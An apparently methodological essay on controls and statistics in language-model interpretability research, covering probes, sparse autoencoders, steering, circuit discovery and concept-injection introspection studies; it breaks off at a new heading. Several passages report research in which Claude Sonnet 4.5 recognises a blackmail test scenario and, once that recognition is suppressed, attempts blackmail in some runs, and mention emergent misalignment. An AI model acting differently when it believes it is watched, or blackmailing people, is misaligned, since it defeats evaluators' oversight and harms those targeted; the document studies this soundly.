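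p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks does as well as the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05. The paper applies this test to three probing tasks.

| What the probe predicts | Trained network | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
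| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Much better at every layer | No layer distinguishable |
| Part of speech | BERT | Better, especially in the middle layers | Better only in the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160m, a small language model | Far better | Clearly better by the final layers |

For the third task, the researchers randomised only the layers that process the words and kept the trained word vectors. A probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. This fell to about 38% after the vectors passed through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was well beyond chance. So this model's layers do add some geographical structure, but comparing them only with guessing would have overstated how much, because the result would have included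 what the word vectors already contained.

The test measures only what training added, so BERT may still represent sentiment despite the sentiment result. The probe also used only an average over each sentence, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, though it never reached significance. The paper gives a similar warning about parts of speech. Layers that fail the test still contain grammatical information, much of which comes from the words themselves.

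A fully randomised network is one of several null models, meaning versions of the system that lack the mechanism being tested. Keeping the trained word vectors while randomising the layers, as in the geography task, tests what the layers add. Resetting a single block of layers tests whether that block matters. A partly trained copy of the network can show whether the effect depends on late training. Many of these null models take little work to create because the researcher does not have to retrain anything.

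### Sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers who find a sparse-autoencoder feature that is active on texts about legal disputes may claim that the model has a concept of legal disputes. The first rival explanation is that a sparse autoencoder would find such features in any network that processes text. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The features still looked interpretable, and automated interpretability scores were similar for random and trained networks.

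Based on the probe experiments, this may be because random layers preserve a good deal of information about which words are in the input. Texts about legal disputes share many words, so a feature could be active on the right texts even if the network has learned nothing about law. A list of sensible-looking features, or a high average interpretability score, is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the corresponding concepts, though this doesn't mean that the features of trained networks are artefacts. A more informative study would train a second autoencoder on a randomised copy of the same network and report which kinds of features appear only in the trained network. Separately, features can vary with the autoencoder's seed.

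The second rival explanation is that the feature is real but its label is wrong, because the texts that activate it may have more than one thing in common. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a feature in one of Anthropic's Claude models that was most active on scientific prose, including passages on neutron capture and on measuring the Hubble constant, which would have made "technical exposition" a reasonable label. When they used another method to list the words that the feature disposes the model to say, the list included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The feature was also active on hoax papers and on an artificial test scenario in which the model could blackmail someone.

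The two labels lead to different predictions about suppressing the feature. If the feature stands for technical prose, suppressing it should not change how often the model recognises the blackmail scenario as a test. The number of responses in which the model called it a test fell from 28 out of 50 to 10, which favours the second label. Gurnee and colleagues do not report alongside this result what happened when they suppressed an unrelated feature equally strongly, so some of the drop could be a general effect of interfering with the model.

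### Steering and ablation

Researchers support causal claims, such as "this direction makes the model refuse", by adding a vector (steering) or removing something (ablation). The first rival explanation is that any change of the same size would have the same effect. The standard control is a size-matched perturbation, which is a random vector with the same length as the one under study. If the vector under study makes the model refuse and the random one does not, the direction matters as well as the size.

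Two vectors of equal length can disturb a network to very different degrees. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and a random vector may largely miss the directions that later layers respond to. In the middle of Claude Sonnet 4.5's network, Gurnee and colleagues found that the next layer's main processing step amplified the directions they were studying up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. A random vector r with the same length as v may therefore be too weak a control. If the model fails at a task with v but not with r, v may have damaged its processing in general while r did hardly any damage.

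An impact-matched perturbation tests this second rival. The researcher lengthens the random vector until it damages the output as much as v does. The researcher has to measure damage by something other than the claimed effect, because matching on that effect would make the two conditions equal by design. Suppose, with invented numbers, that v halves a model's accuracy on two-step reasoning and changes its predicted next word at 5% of positions in ordinary text. A random vector of the same length changes only 1% of the predictions and leaves reasoning intact, so the researcher lengthens it until it also changes 5%. If the longer vector also halves reasoning accuracy, general damage is enough to explain the effect of v, but if reasoning is still intact, general damage does not explain it.

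Both controls are worth reporting, because the lengthened vector no longer matches v in size and may push the activations far outside their normal range. Neither control shows that v represents the proposed concept rather than a closely related one. Testing that requires comparing v with a vector for the related concept.

Redundancy is another possible explanation of an ablation result, and random-vector controls do not rule it out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1, copies it to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. One researcher sets B to 0, finds that the output still equals X, and concludes that the mechanism runs through A. Another sets A to 0 and concludes that it runs through B. Both accounts predict the output perfectly, and neither is simpler. A researcher can test them by setting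 each node to 1 in turn while X is 0. The output is 1 both times, and only an account that includes both nodes predicts both results. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

The paper's main proposal follows from this. It recommends treating an explanation as an estimate, subject to the standards of statistical and causal inference. The researcher first states which questions the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation are candidates, and how to measure errors. If q is a question and D is the difference between the network's answer and the explanation's answer, then

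error of an explanation = average of D over the questions q

The researcher reports the error of the best explanation, along with its uncertainty and its performance on null models. If several explanations have the same error, the researcher reports all of them. In the example, a correct report of the ablation results would be "either pathway is sufficient", not "the mechanism runs through A".

One could object that the known failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. The paper replies that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe capacity, are themselves statistical, and that researchers have introduced them case by case. The reply is fair, but the evidence for the broader framework is thin. The paper's experiments apply the randomised-network test only to probes, and it calls the framework tentative. The paper also exempts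 exploratory work, which produces hypotheses for others to test. The framework doesn't prevent a researcher from choosing questions or candidates that favour a preferred explanation, although readers could see the choice.

### The controls in the global workspace study

Gurnee and colleagues' study shows how these controls work together, because it makes a broad claim and tests many rival explanations for parts of it. It was published on 6 July 2026 with Anthropic's companion post, *A global workspace in language models*. The researchers claim that language models have a small set of internal representations that they can report, control and reason with, while most of their processing happens outside this set. They compare the set to the global workspace, which a theory in neuroscience uses to explain how information in the brain becomes available for speech and deliberate thought.

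The Jacobian lens is a method for finding these representations. For each word in the model's vocabulary (or token, which may be only part of a word), it calculates which small change to the activations at a given layer would, on average over 1,000 texts, make the model more likely to output that word then or later. This gives one vector per word. Researchers can use the lens to list the words whose vectors are strongest in the activations at any moment, or to swap one word's vector for another's.

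In one experiment, the model completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When the researchers swapped the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector, the answer became 6. They took this as evidence that the model reasons by way of the unspoken word "spider". An obvious rival explanation is that the "spider" vector contains some of the vector for "8", so the swap changes the answer directly. To check, they also swapped the vectors for the answers themselves. If the rival explanation were right, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth, but the swaps of unspoken words took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network.

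The researchers also tested whether any representation of a concept would work as well as the lens vectors. They made concept vectors by another method and split each one into a part that a few lens vectors could reproduce (the lens part) and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of a vector's variance. They scaled both parts to the same size and used each to try to change what the model said when it had to think of, for example, a sport. The lens part put the new answer among the model's top five in 59% of trials, and the remainder did so in 5%. Some advantage is unsurprising, because the lens method selects directions that affect what the model says. A similar test on two-step reasoning is therefore more informative. In that test, the lens part changed the answer in 61% of trials and the remainder in 28%. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when the researchers stopped it from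 reactivating the lens vectors.

When the researchers ablate many lens vectors at once, the main rival explanation is general damage to the model. Removing the ten strongest vectors at each position, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning almost to zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. This is evidence against uniform damage, but the other tasks may be more robust to damage, since many of them only require the model to choose an option or copy a phrase.

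The study comes closest to controlling for general damage in its experiments on how models describe experience. Ablation made the descriptions more mechanical, while size-matched perturbations had little effect. The researchers built some of these perturbations from the model's own activations on unrelated text and others from sparse-autoencoder features, which are better comparisons than purely random directions. They also had the model write stories. Ablation lowered the graded quality only slightly, so the model could evidently still write, but it still reduced the language of experience. Because amplification differed tenfold, a perturbation matched in impact would be a stricter test than one matched in size.

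A similar issue arises with attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of heads that most selectively relay lens vectors, and the rate at which the model reported an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not reduce the rate. But switching off the selected heads also did more general damage, changing the predicted next word at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. That difference seems too small to explain the drop, and switching off more random heads until they also changed 5% would test this.

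The most quotable result has a weaker comparison. In the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it did so in 13 of 180. They conclude that recognising the test was one cause of its good behaviour. But the figures only compare removing these vectors with removing none, and removing a similar number of unrelated vectors might also have made the model behave worse. The rate at which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, so the intervention had its intended effect, but it may have had others too.

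The researchers told models to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence. The concept appeared in the lens, and it almost never did without the instruction. This could reflect deliberate control over what the model is thinking, or just the fact that the instruction names the concept. To test this, the researchers added a condition in which the prompt mentioned the concept without asking the model to think about it. On two of the three tasks, mentioning the concept worked nearly as well as the instruction. The remaining evidence is for control in the other direction, since the concept appeared much less often when the models were told it was irrelevant than when the prompt merely mentioned it.

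Showing a draft to people who know the rival theories is a practical way to find missing controls while there is still time to run them. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey in May and June 2026. The report they were commenting on was still changing then, partly in response to their queries.

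Gurnee and colleagues list several questions that their controls do not answer. The lens shows almost nothing in the first third of the network, and they do not know whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read them. As a partial check, they gave the model an artificial blend of two country names and tracked the activations without the lens. The activations began to settle sharply on one country at about the depth where the lens starts to work, so something changes there, but they still consider the question open. The lens also misses concepts that have no single-token name, so a word's absence from the lens is weak evidence that the model is not representing the concept.

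Gurnee and colleagues are most explicit about an unrun control in their experiment on suppressing thoughts. They told the model not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The concept usually appeared in the lens anyway, and the word "damn" appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% in the same model before its training as an assistant. When they told the model to think about the concept, "damn" never appeared. They tentatively interpret this as the model registering its own failure, but add that they have not shown that the failure causes the word to appear, since the instruction alone might do so. Removing the concept's vector while the model copies the sentence, so that the suppression succeeds, would test whether "damn" still appears without the failure.

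## Saying what a single run or a small sample can support

Even the right control can rest on too few observations. Lindsey found no false positives in 100 sham trials. This shows that the false-positive rate is low, but not that it is zero, and the result applies only to the models, prompt and grader he used. An author therefore has to work out how large an effect the data could have missed, and what someone would have to repeat before extending the claim.

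### Choosing what to repeat

Suppose a team injects 50 concepts into one model, asks about each in 10 different wordings, and collects 20 replies to every combination, for a total of 10,000 trials. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the 20 replies show how much the answer varies by chance. But the team may have picked easy concepts or leading wordings, injected at an unusually favourable layer, or used a lenient grader. The model also came from one training run with one seed. Another 10,000 trials would narrow the uncertainty about this model, but they wouldn't show whether a model from another training run would give similar results.

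What a team has to repeat depends on what it wants to claim. The 2025 guide *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* likewise takes the model, the prompt condition or the run as the unit, depending on the claim.

| Claim | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| This model rarely gives a false positive with this prompt | Replies |
| It rarely does so however the question is worded | Prompt wordings |
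| It can detect concepts other than the ones tested | Concepts |
| Detection works best at this layer | Separate sets of trials at each layer |
| The replies really do claim a detection | Graders, including human ones |
| This kind of training produces the ability | Training runs with different seeds |
| Language models have the ability | Models, preferably from different developers |

A claim about one released model, such as Claude Opus 4.1, does not require results from other training seeds. Outsiders cannot retrain the model, and its users want to know about that model in particular. But testing whether a training method produces introspection takes runs with more than one seed, because a single run cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the seed.

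*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* points out that even with the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's replies, set to zero, replies can still vary because of rounding differences and unannounced model updates, and that this setting does not test other wordings.

The choice of questions and grader can greatly affect a measured rate. Jan Betley and colleagues studied models that give harmful answers on many subjects after training on a narrow set of bad examples. They found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Nadaf (2026) later studied the same effect in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, using another language model as the grader. It was supposed to score answers from 0 to 100 but used only about ten different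 values, so the share of answers below the cut-off of 30 mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score.

Treating every reply as an independent observation makes a result look more precise than it is, because replies to the same prompt tend to be alike. If each prompt has m replies, and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more than replies to different prompts) to 1 (identical), the variance of the average is larger than for independent replies by a factor known as the design effect:

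design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Nadaf avoided this error by treating the prompt as the unit of analysis. In one set of 2,100 answers, from three training seeds and 83 prompts, 27.7% were misaligned, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. If the answers had all been independent, the interval would have been about 25.8% to 29.6%, less than a third as wide.

A reader needs both counts to notice the difference. In the *REFORMS checklist template*, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues ask for the number of distinct individuals as well as the number of rows, for example 5,000 patients and 10,000 rows. The team in the example above would report 10,000 trials, 50 concepts, 10 wordings and one model.

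Adding models to a study helps less than adding independent samples would. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) notes that models are not independent of one another, since many learned from similar text and some from text that other models wrote. Small samples also produce more false alarms than expected. According to *GYROval* (2026), when the model is the unit of analysis and there are only 11 to 20 models, tests meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8–12% of the time.

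### No false positives in n trials

If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Sham trials, none positive | Upper limit on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

When no false positives occur in n trials, 3/n is a quick estimate of the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate. The formula that many papers use for the interval around a proportion, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), fails in this case because it gives an interval of zero width, which would mean that 30 trials were enough to rule out false positives entirely. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, argues against intervals of this type for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred data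 points.

The limit matters most when the detection rate is low. If a model reports 20% of injections and gives no false positives in 100 sham trials, false positives clearly can't explain the 20% rate. But if it reports 8% of injections and gives no false positives in only 30 sham trials, its true false-positive rate could also be 8%.

The calculation assumes independent trials. Suppose the 100 sham trials consist of 10 wordings with 10 replies each. If the wording completely determines the answer, the team has effectively run 10 trials, and the upper limit is 26% rather than 3%. The team cannot tell from the data how similar replies to the same wording tend to be, because all 100 answers were the same. It can report both limits or use more wordings with fewer replies to each.

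### Three training seeds

Suppose a team trains a model three times with different seeds, and the three versions detect 14%, 20% and 26% of injected concepts. The mean is 20% and the standard deviation s is 6 percentage points. For k runs, the 95% interval for the mean is

mean ± t × s / √k

where t is a multiplier that allows for having estimated s from so few runs. For three runs t is 4.30, and 4.30/√3 is 2.48, so the interval is the mean ± 2.48 standard deviations. Here that is 20 ± 15 points, or 5% to 35%.

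Each added run narrows the interval a lot at first. With two runs the interval is ± 8.98 standard deviations, with five ± 1.24, and with ten ± 0.72. A single run has no standard deviation, so it has no interval. The formula also assumes that results across seeds roughly follow a bell curve, and three runs are too few to confirm that.

Error bars in papers often show something other than a 95% interval. In this example, a bar of one standard error, s/√k, would be ± 3.5 points, less than a quarter of the width of the 95% interval. Bars based on the variation between trials within each run might be narrower still, and they would not measure variation between seeds. The NeurIPS machine-learning conference's checklist, as reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), asks authors to state whether a bar shows the standard deviation or the standard error, and which factors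 of variability it captures.

### Reporting the best layer

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of detecting an injected concept at each of 15 layers, and a team runs 50 trials per layer. The expected count is 5 detections per layer, but by chance some layers will have more and others fewer. If the trials are independent, the highest observed rate among the 15 layers will average about 18%, and it will be at least 16% in 86% of such studies. A paper that reports only the best layer would overstate the detection rate by almost a factor of two. It would probably also name a layer that is no better than the others.

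Reporting only the best setting exaggerates the detection rate more when a study tries several injection strengths and prompt wordings as well as several layers. Lindsey's 20% was for the best layer and strength, so selection could have inflated it. Selection can't account for the whole figure, because it can't create detections if the true rate is zero at every setting.

To correct this, the team uses the first set of trials only to choose the layer, strength and wording. It then fixes these settings, runs new trials, and reports the new rate as the main result. In the example, the expected result is now 10%, and with 200 new trials the 95% interval would be roughly ± 4 points. The new trials should use new concepts, because the chosen layer may work unusually well for the concepts in the first set. A team that cannot run more trials can divide its concepts in half at the start, using one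 half to choose the settings and the other to measure the rate.

If neither is possible, the author can report the results for all 15 layers, so readers can see how far the best one stands out. Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers to report the range of settings they tried and how they chose among them.

### When a difference is not significant

Papers often use controls to claim that something has no effect, such as "random vectors did not change the detection rate". The evidence is usually a difference that is not statistically significant, which means only that the data are compatible with no difference, and they may also be compatible with a large one.

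Suppose a model answers "yes" in 5 of 50 trials without a random vector and in 7 of 50 with one. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −9 to +17 points. It is not significant, but the random vector could have more than doubled the rate. A smaller study would have been even less likely to find a significant difference, so an author who treats non-significance as proof of no effect benefits from collecting less data.

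An equivalence test requires positive evidence that the effect is small:

1. Before seeing the data, the author chooses a margin, the largest effect that would not matter for the claim. If the claimed effect is 20 points, the margin might be 5.
2. The author tests whether the data rule out an effect of +5 points or more, and whether they rule out one of −5 points or less, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and +5.
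3. If it does, the author can report that any effect is probably smaller than 5 points. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive.

In the example, the 90% interval runs from about −7 to +15 points, so the test is inconclusive. With 1,000 trials per condition and rates of 12% and 13%, the interval would run from about −1.4 to +3.4 points, which supports a claim of no effect larger than 5 points. When the true rate is about 12% in both conditions, a team needs roughly 720 trials per condition for an 80% chance of passing the test at this 5-point margin. Authors have to justify the margin they choose, because almost any result passes if the margin is wide enough.

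Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show another way to state the limits of a negative result. They studied circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that are enough to reproduce a behaviour. They found no reliable evidence that a model copies rare and common words by different computations. They reported that the smallest advantage their test had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.013 to 0.026 accuracy points, depending on the model. They also trained small networks to perform a task by two rules that depended on different components, and confirmed that their method could tell the two apart. Without such a check, a negative result could mean that the method never finds differences.

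### Sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds

If a sparse autoencoder's features are properties of the model, training a second autoencoder with only the seed changed should produce the same features. In 2024, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* compared two seeds and described its training as robust to the seed.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders from different random seeds on the same data in the same order. They paired features between two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if both of the vectors that define one feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the matching vectors of the other. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.) Two autoencoders with about 32,000 features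 each, trained on Pythia-160m, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When they compared nine seeds on Pythia-160m, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had convincing labels, so a good label does not show that a feature will reappear with another seed.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports on 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature of one autoencoder reappeared in about 75% of the others. About 52% of the features reappeared in nearly every run, and 9.8% in almost none. Longer training reduced that last share only to about 8%. Features reappeared more often than in Paulo and Belrose's work, but the autoencoders were smaller, and Paulo and Belrose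 had found that overlap falls as autoencoders grow.

The unstable features had less effect on the model. Many responded to word fragments or punctuation, and removing them did little damage even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. But the unstable features of different runs occupied much the same region of activation space, so they were not pure noise. The autoencoders seem to have divided the same region differently. If so, the claim "the model represents something in this region" may survive a change of seed even though "the model has this particular feature" does not.

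Retraining with other seeds can also expose the meaningless but well-labelled features that Heap and colleagues found in random networks. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison with a randomised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply. Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder, so an author cannot assume that one design's stability applies to another. An older design had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

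### Automatically found circuits

A program can find a circuit by estimating how much each connection in the network contributes to a behaviour, averaging the estimates over many prompts and keeping the connections with the largest effects. Researchers compare two circuits by their Jaccard overlap, the number of connections in both divided by the number in either.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three simple language tasks. They made 100 new data sets for each by drawing prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit each time. The mean overlap between circuits was 0.561, which for two circuits of 100 connections each means about 72 in common. Newly generated data sets and paraphrased prompts gave more stable circuits, with overlaps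 of about 0.79 and 0.80. Changing the analysis settings could reduce the overlap much further, in one comparison to 0.086 between a circuit and the typical circuit for the same model and task.

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 such resamples. This cutoff is a convention. Because the overlap counts all connections equally, it could hide a stable core among connections that change from one resample to the next.

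Part of the instability comes from the method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, developed a different way of scoring connections. The resulting circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as the standard method's, and often more. They also found variation that better scoring would not remove. When they extracted a separate circuit for each prompt, GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Averaging over templates can hide this split, which may be why Méloux and colleagues found paraphrasing less disruptive.

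Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked what would happen if two competent analysts made different but defensible choices. The study used one task on GPT-2 small, in which the model has to complete "After Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a letter to" with "Anna". It ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all drawn from published implementations and registered in advance. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits overlapped by only 4%. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about where and how widely the model performs the task. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common one located the behaviour in early layers (41.1%) and the next most common in late layers (28.5%).

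Fixing the random seed, which determined the prompts used in this study, lowered the disagreement by only 0.1 percentage points, while fixing the evaluation metric lowered it by about 14. An analyst who repeated the search with five seeds and changed nothing else would have gained false confidence. However, the 73.2% figure gives all surviving combinations equal weight, including some that few analysts might choose, and over half of the surviving combinations use the same one of the four metrics. The circuits were also not arbitrary, since statements differed in about 27% of pairs of same-size circuits, compared with 42% for random circuits.

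Different circuits may still perform the same computation. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, three for each combination of model and word-frequency condition. The circuits differed in structure, but each worked well on the words used for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core common to most conditions kept at least 99% of the performance. Mahale's circuits were not interchangeable, perhaps because that study varied the analysis settings as well as the prompts. Both results are reasons not to call one extracted circuit "the" mechanism.

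A less detailed claim can be much more stable. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used two samples of examples to find circuits in Gemma-2-2B, then built steering vectors from those circuits. The circuits from the two samples had overlaps of 0.58 on one task and 0.77 on the other, but the vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. Some methods are also more stable than others. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeated its procedure with 40 seeds on 100 classes of images and reports a mean overlap of 0.973. The seeds varied the procedure's random deletions, so this figure does not show whether the overlap would be as high with other settings.

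### Writing up the only run

A single run can support some claims. One model that reliably detects injections shows that such a model can exist, and one that fails shows that not all models do. A single run cannot show how often a training method works, or that one method works better than another.

An author with the resources for only one training run can usually still repeat parts of the study that need fewer resources. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that resampling can reuse stored activations, so checking an analysis on 100 resampled data sets may take little extra computing. Trying new wordings and adding a second grader also take few resources compared with training. These repeats support a firmer claim about the one model, but they can't provide an estimate for the next training run, however many are done.

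*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) states that limited computing resources allowed only one training run per condition, so its comparisons are only descriptive, and firm conclusions would need at least five seeds. It also warns that successive steps of one training run are not independent observations, which keeps readers from mistaking a long training curve for a large sample.

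A limitations statement should give the number of runs, what the error bars cover and which conclusion the author is not drawing. For a study that compares a model before and after extra training, it could read: "We trained one model with one seed. It detected 8 of 100 concepts before the extra training and 20 after. Our error bars cover only variation between concepts, so we cannot say whether another training run would show a similar rise."

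## Running the missing control, narrowing the claim or disclosing the gap

An author who discovers a missing control can run it, narrow the claim until it no longer depends on the result, or keep the claim and disclose the gap. Disclosure is tempting because it takes only a sentence or two, but it is enough only when the claim in the title and abstract would still be true if the control gave an unfavorable result.

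### Choosing what to do about a gap

1. The author writes down the worst plausible result of the control and rereads the headline as if that result had come in. If the headline would still be true, disclosing the gap is enough.
2. If the headline would be false, the author works out what the control costs, and runs it if the cost is bearable.
3. If the control is too expensive or impossible, the author looks for a wording that would be true whichever way it came out, and uses that wording in the title and abstract too.
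4. If no such wording is worth publishing as a finding, the author presents the claim as a hypothesis, next to its rival.

A result is plausible if a known rival explanation predicts it and nothing in the paper rules it out. Without that restriction, authors would have to run every control a critic could imagine. The costs in these examples are rough guesses.

| Claim and gap | Worst plausible result | Headline then | Cost | What to do |
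|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The model represents sentiment"; no test on sentences of matched length | Accuracy falls to 50% | False | An afternoon | Run the control |
| "Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reports injected concepts"; no other developer's model tested | Other models never do | True | Weeks | Disclose |
| "This training method improves introspection"; one seed | A second seed shows no improvement | False | Another training run | Run it, or claim only that one model improved |
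| "Claude registers that someone altered its activations"; no gaslight trials | Claude also reports injections on gaslight trials | False | Small for Anthropic, impossible for outsiders | Anthropic can run it; outsiders can claim only that Claude tells injected trials from sham trials |

In self-report studies, the missing control often takes only one more prompt, because the model is already running and the team has already made the vectors. If the team leaves it out, the work falls to someone else. In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) point out that outsiders who doubt a result may have to reconstruct the method from a sparse description, persuade the authors to share their data, and perhaps repeat the whole study.

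Narrowing a claim works only if the new wording is true whichever way the missing control turns out. In an appendix, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues define "introspection" as a report that depends causally on the model's internal states and requires privileged access. They then consider three rival explanations, and argue that their evidence counts against two of them as full explanations but leaves the third open for at least part of the results. This is unusually precise, but the word "introspection" is also in the paper's title, where readers will give it its ordinary meaning.

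*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) claims only "partial introspection" in its subtitle. In Llama-3.1-8B, a shift towards affirmative answers fully explained the model's yes/no detection of injected concepts. Singh and colleagues argue that behavioural evidence alone can never establish a strong claim of introspection. If they are right, a study that records only a model's answers has to narrow such a claim, however many controls it runs.

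### Why disclosure leaves the odds unchanged

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change the odds between a claim and a confound:

odds after = odds before × P(result | claim) / P(result | confound)

Suppose the odds between the two explanations start at 1 to 1, and the observed result has a probability of 0.95 under each. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. Repeating the experiment multiplies them by 1 again, however many trials it adds.

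Now suppose the result would pass a control with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.2 if the confound explains it. These probabilities are not 1 and 0 because samples are small and controls are imperfect.

| Result | Calculation | Odds of claim to confound | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control not run, gap disclosed | none | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Control passed | 0.9/0.2 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
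| Control failed | 0.1/0.8 | 1 to 8 | 11% |

If the claim is equally likely to be true or false, the chance that it fails the control is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 45%. An author who discloses the gap without running the control publishes a headline claim with that chance of failing. Only people who read the limitations section learn how uncertain the claim is.

An author who starts out confident has less to fear from the control but can still learn from it. Odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the claim would rise to about 40 to 1 after a pass and fall to 9 to 8, hardly better than even, after a failure. The control also has to be one that the confound would probably fail. If the confound would pass with probability 0.7, a pass moves even odds only to about 1.3 to 1.

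The calculation assumes that exactly one of the two explanations is right. Often both contribute, and then it is more useful to ask how much of the effect remains after the control removes the confound's share.

A large data set does not make up for an inadequate control. In 2013 Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann reported, based on more than 200,000 records, that Germans with noble-sounding surnames such as Kaiser were more often managers than those called Koch or Bauer. They had controlled for how common each name was, but assumed that its effect was linear. When Uri Simonsohn compared names matched for frequency in an expanded version of the data, the difference disappeared. The three researchers published the new result together.

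### Testing for yes-bias with closer and closer questions

In *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's concept-injection experiment on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B, with 821 concepts. The first version appeared in March 2026. In the second, dated 7 April, they added controls and said they were no longer confident in one of the main conclusions.

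They began with the usual control for yes-bias. They asked each model 20 unrelated questions, such as whether it is a human or whether penguins live at the North Pole, while injecting 10 concepts at 15 layers and 5 strengths, for a total of 750 trials per question. Qwen normally answers no to 18 of the questions. Under injection, it said yes in fewer than 3% of trials on 17 of them and in 22.7% on the other, "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" Llama normally answers no to 19 of the questions. Under injection, it said yes in fewer than 1% of trials on 18 of them and in 11.2% on the other, which asked whether snakes have eyelids.

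Answer rates can hide a push towards "yes", as Godet had objected and a forum post, *Introspection or entropy?*, also argues. Lederman and Mahowald checked the probabilities inside the network and found that, at most layers, the injection lowered the ratio of "yes" to "no" or left it unchanged. A general bias towards "yes" looked unlikely on this evidence.

For the April version, they wrote questions much closer to the experiment. They kept the researcher's introduction and the statement that half the trials would be controls, but changed what the model was supposed to detect to a visual image, the sensation of having hands, a touch, or the sight of the user's face, depending on the trial. When they added the vector at the highest strength about a third of the way through Qwen's network, the model claimed to feel hands in 29% of trials. At the same setting, it answered yes to "Is Donald Trump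 injecting thoughts into a cow's mind?" in 16.3% of trials. Without an injection, it always answered no to the cow question.

So the unrelated questions missed a bias that appears when the question resembles the experiment. The contrast is slightly weaker than it looks, because the low rates are averages over every layer and strength, including many where injection has little effect, while 29% and 16.3% come from a single setting. The closer questions are still the better control because they share the framing that might be producing the yes answers.

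Lederman and Mahowald point out that the model reported actual injections more often, in about 30–60% of trials, and take this as support for some genuine access. It is some support, but Godet's objection applies here too. The model is presumably surer of its "no" about the cow, so we can't simply attribute the difference between 16% and 60% to introspection.

### Asking the model about another model

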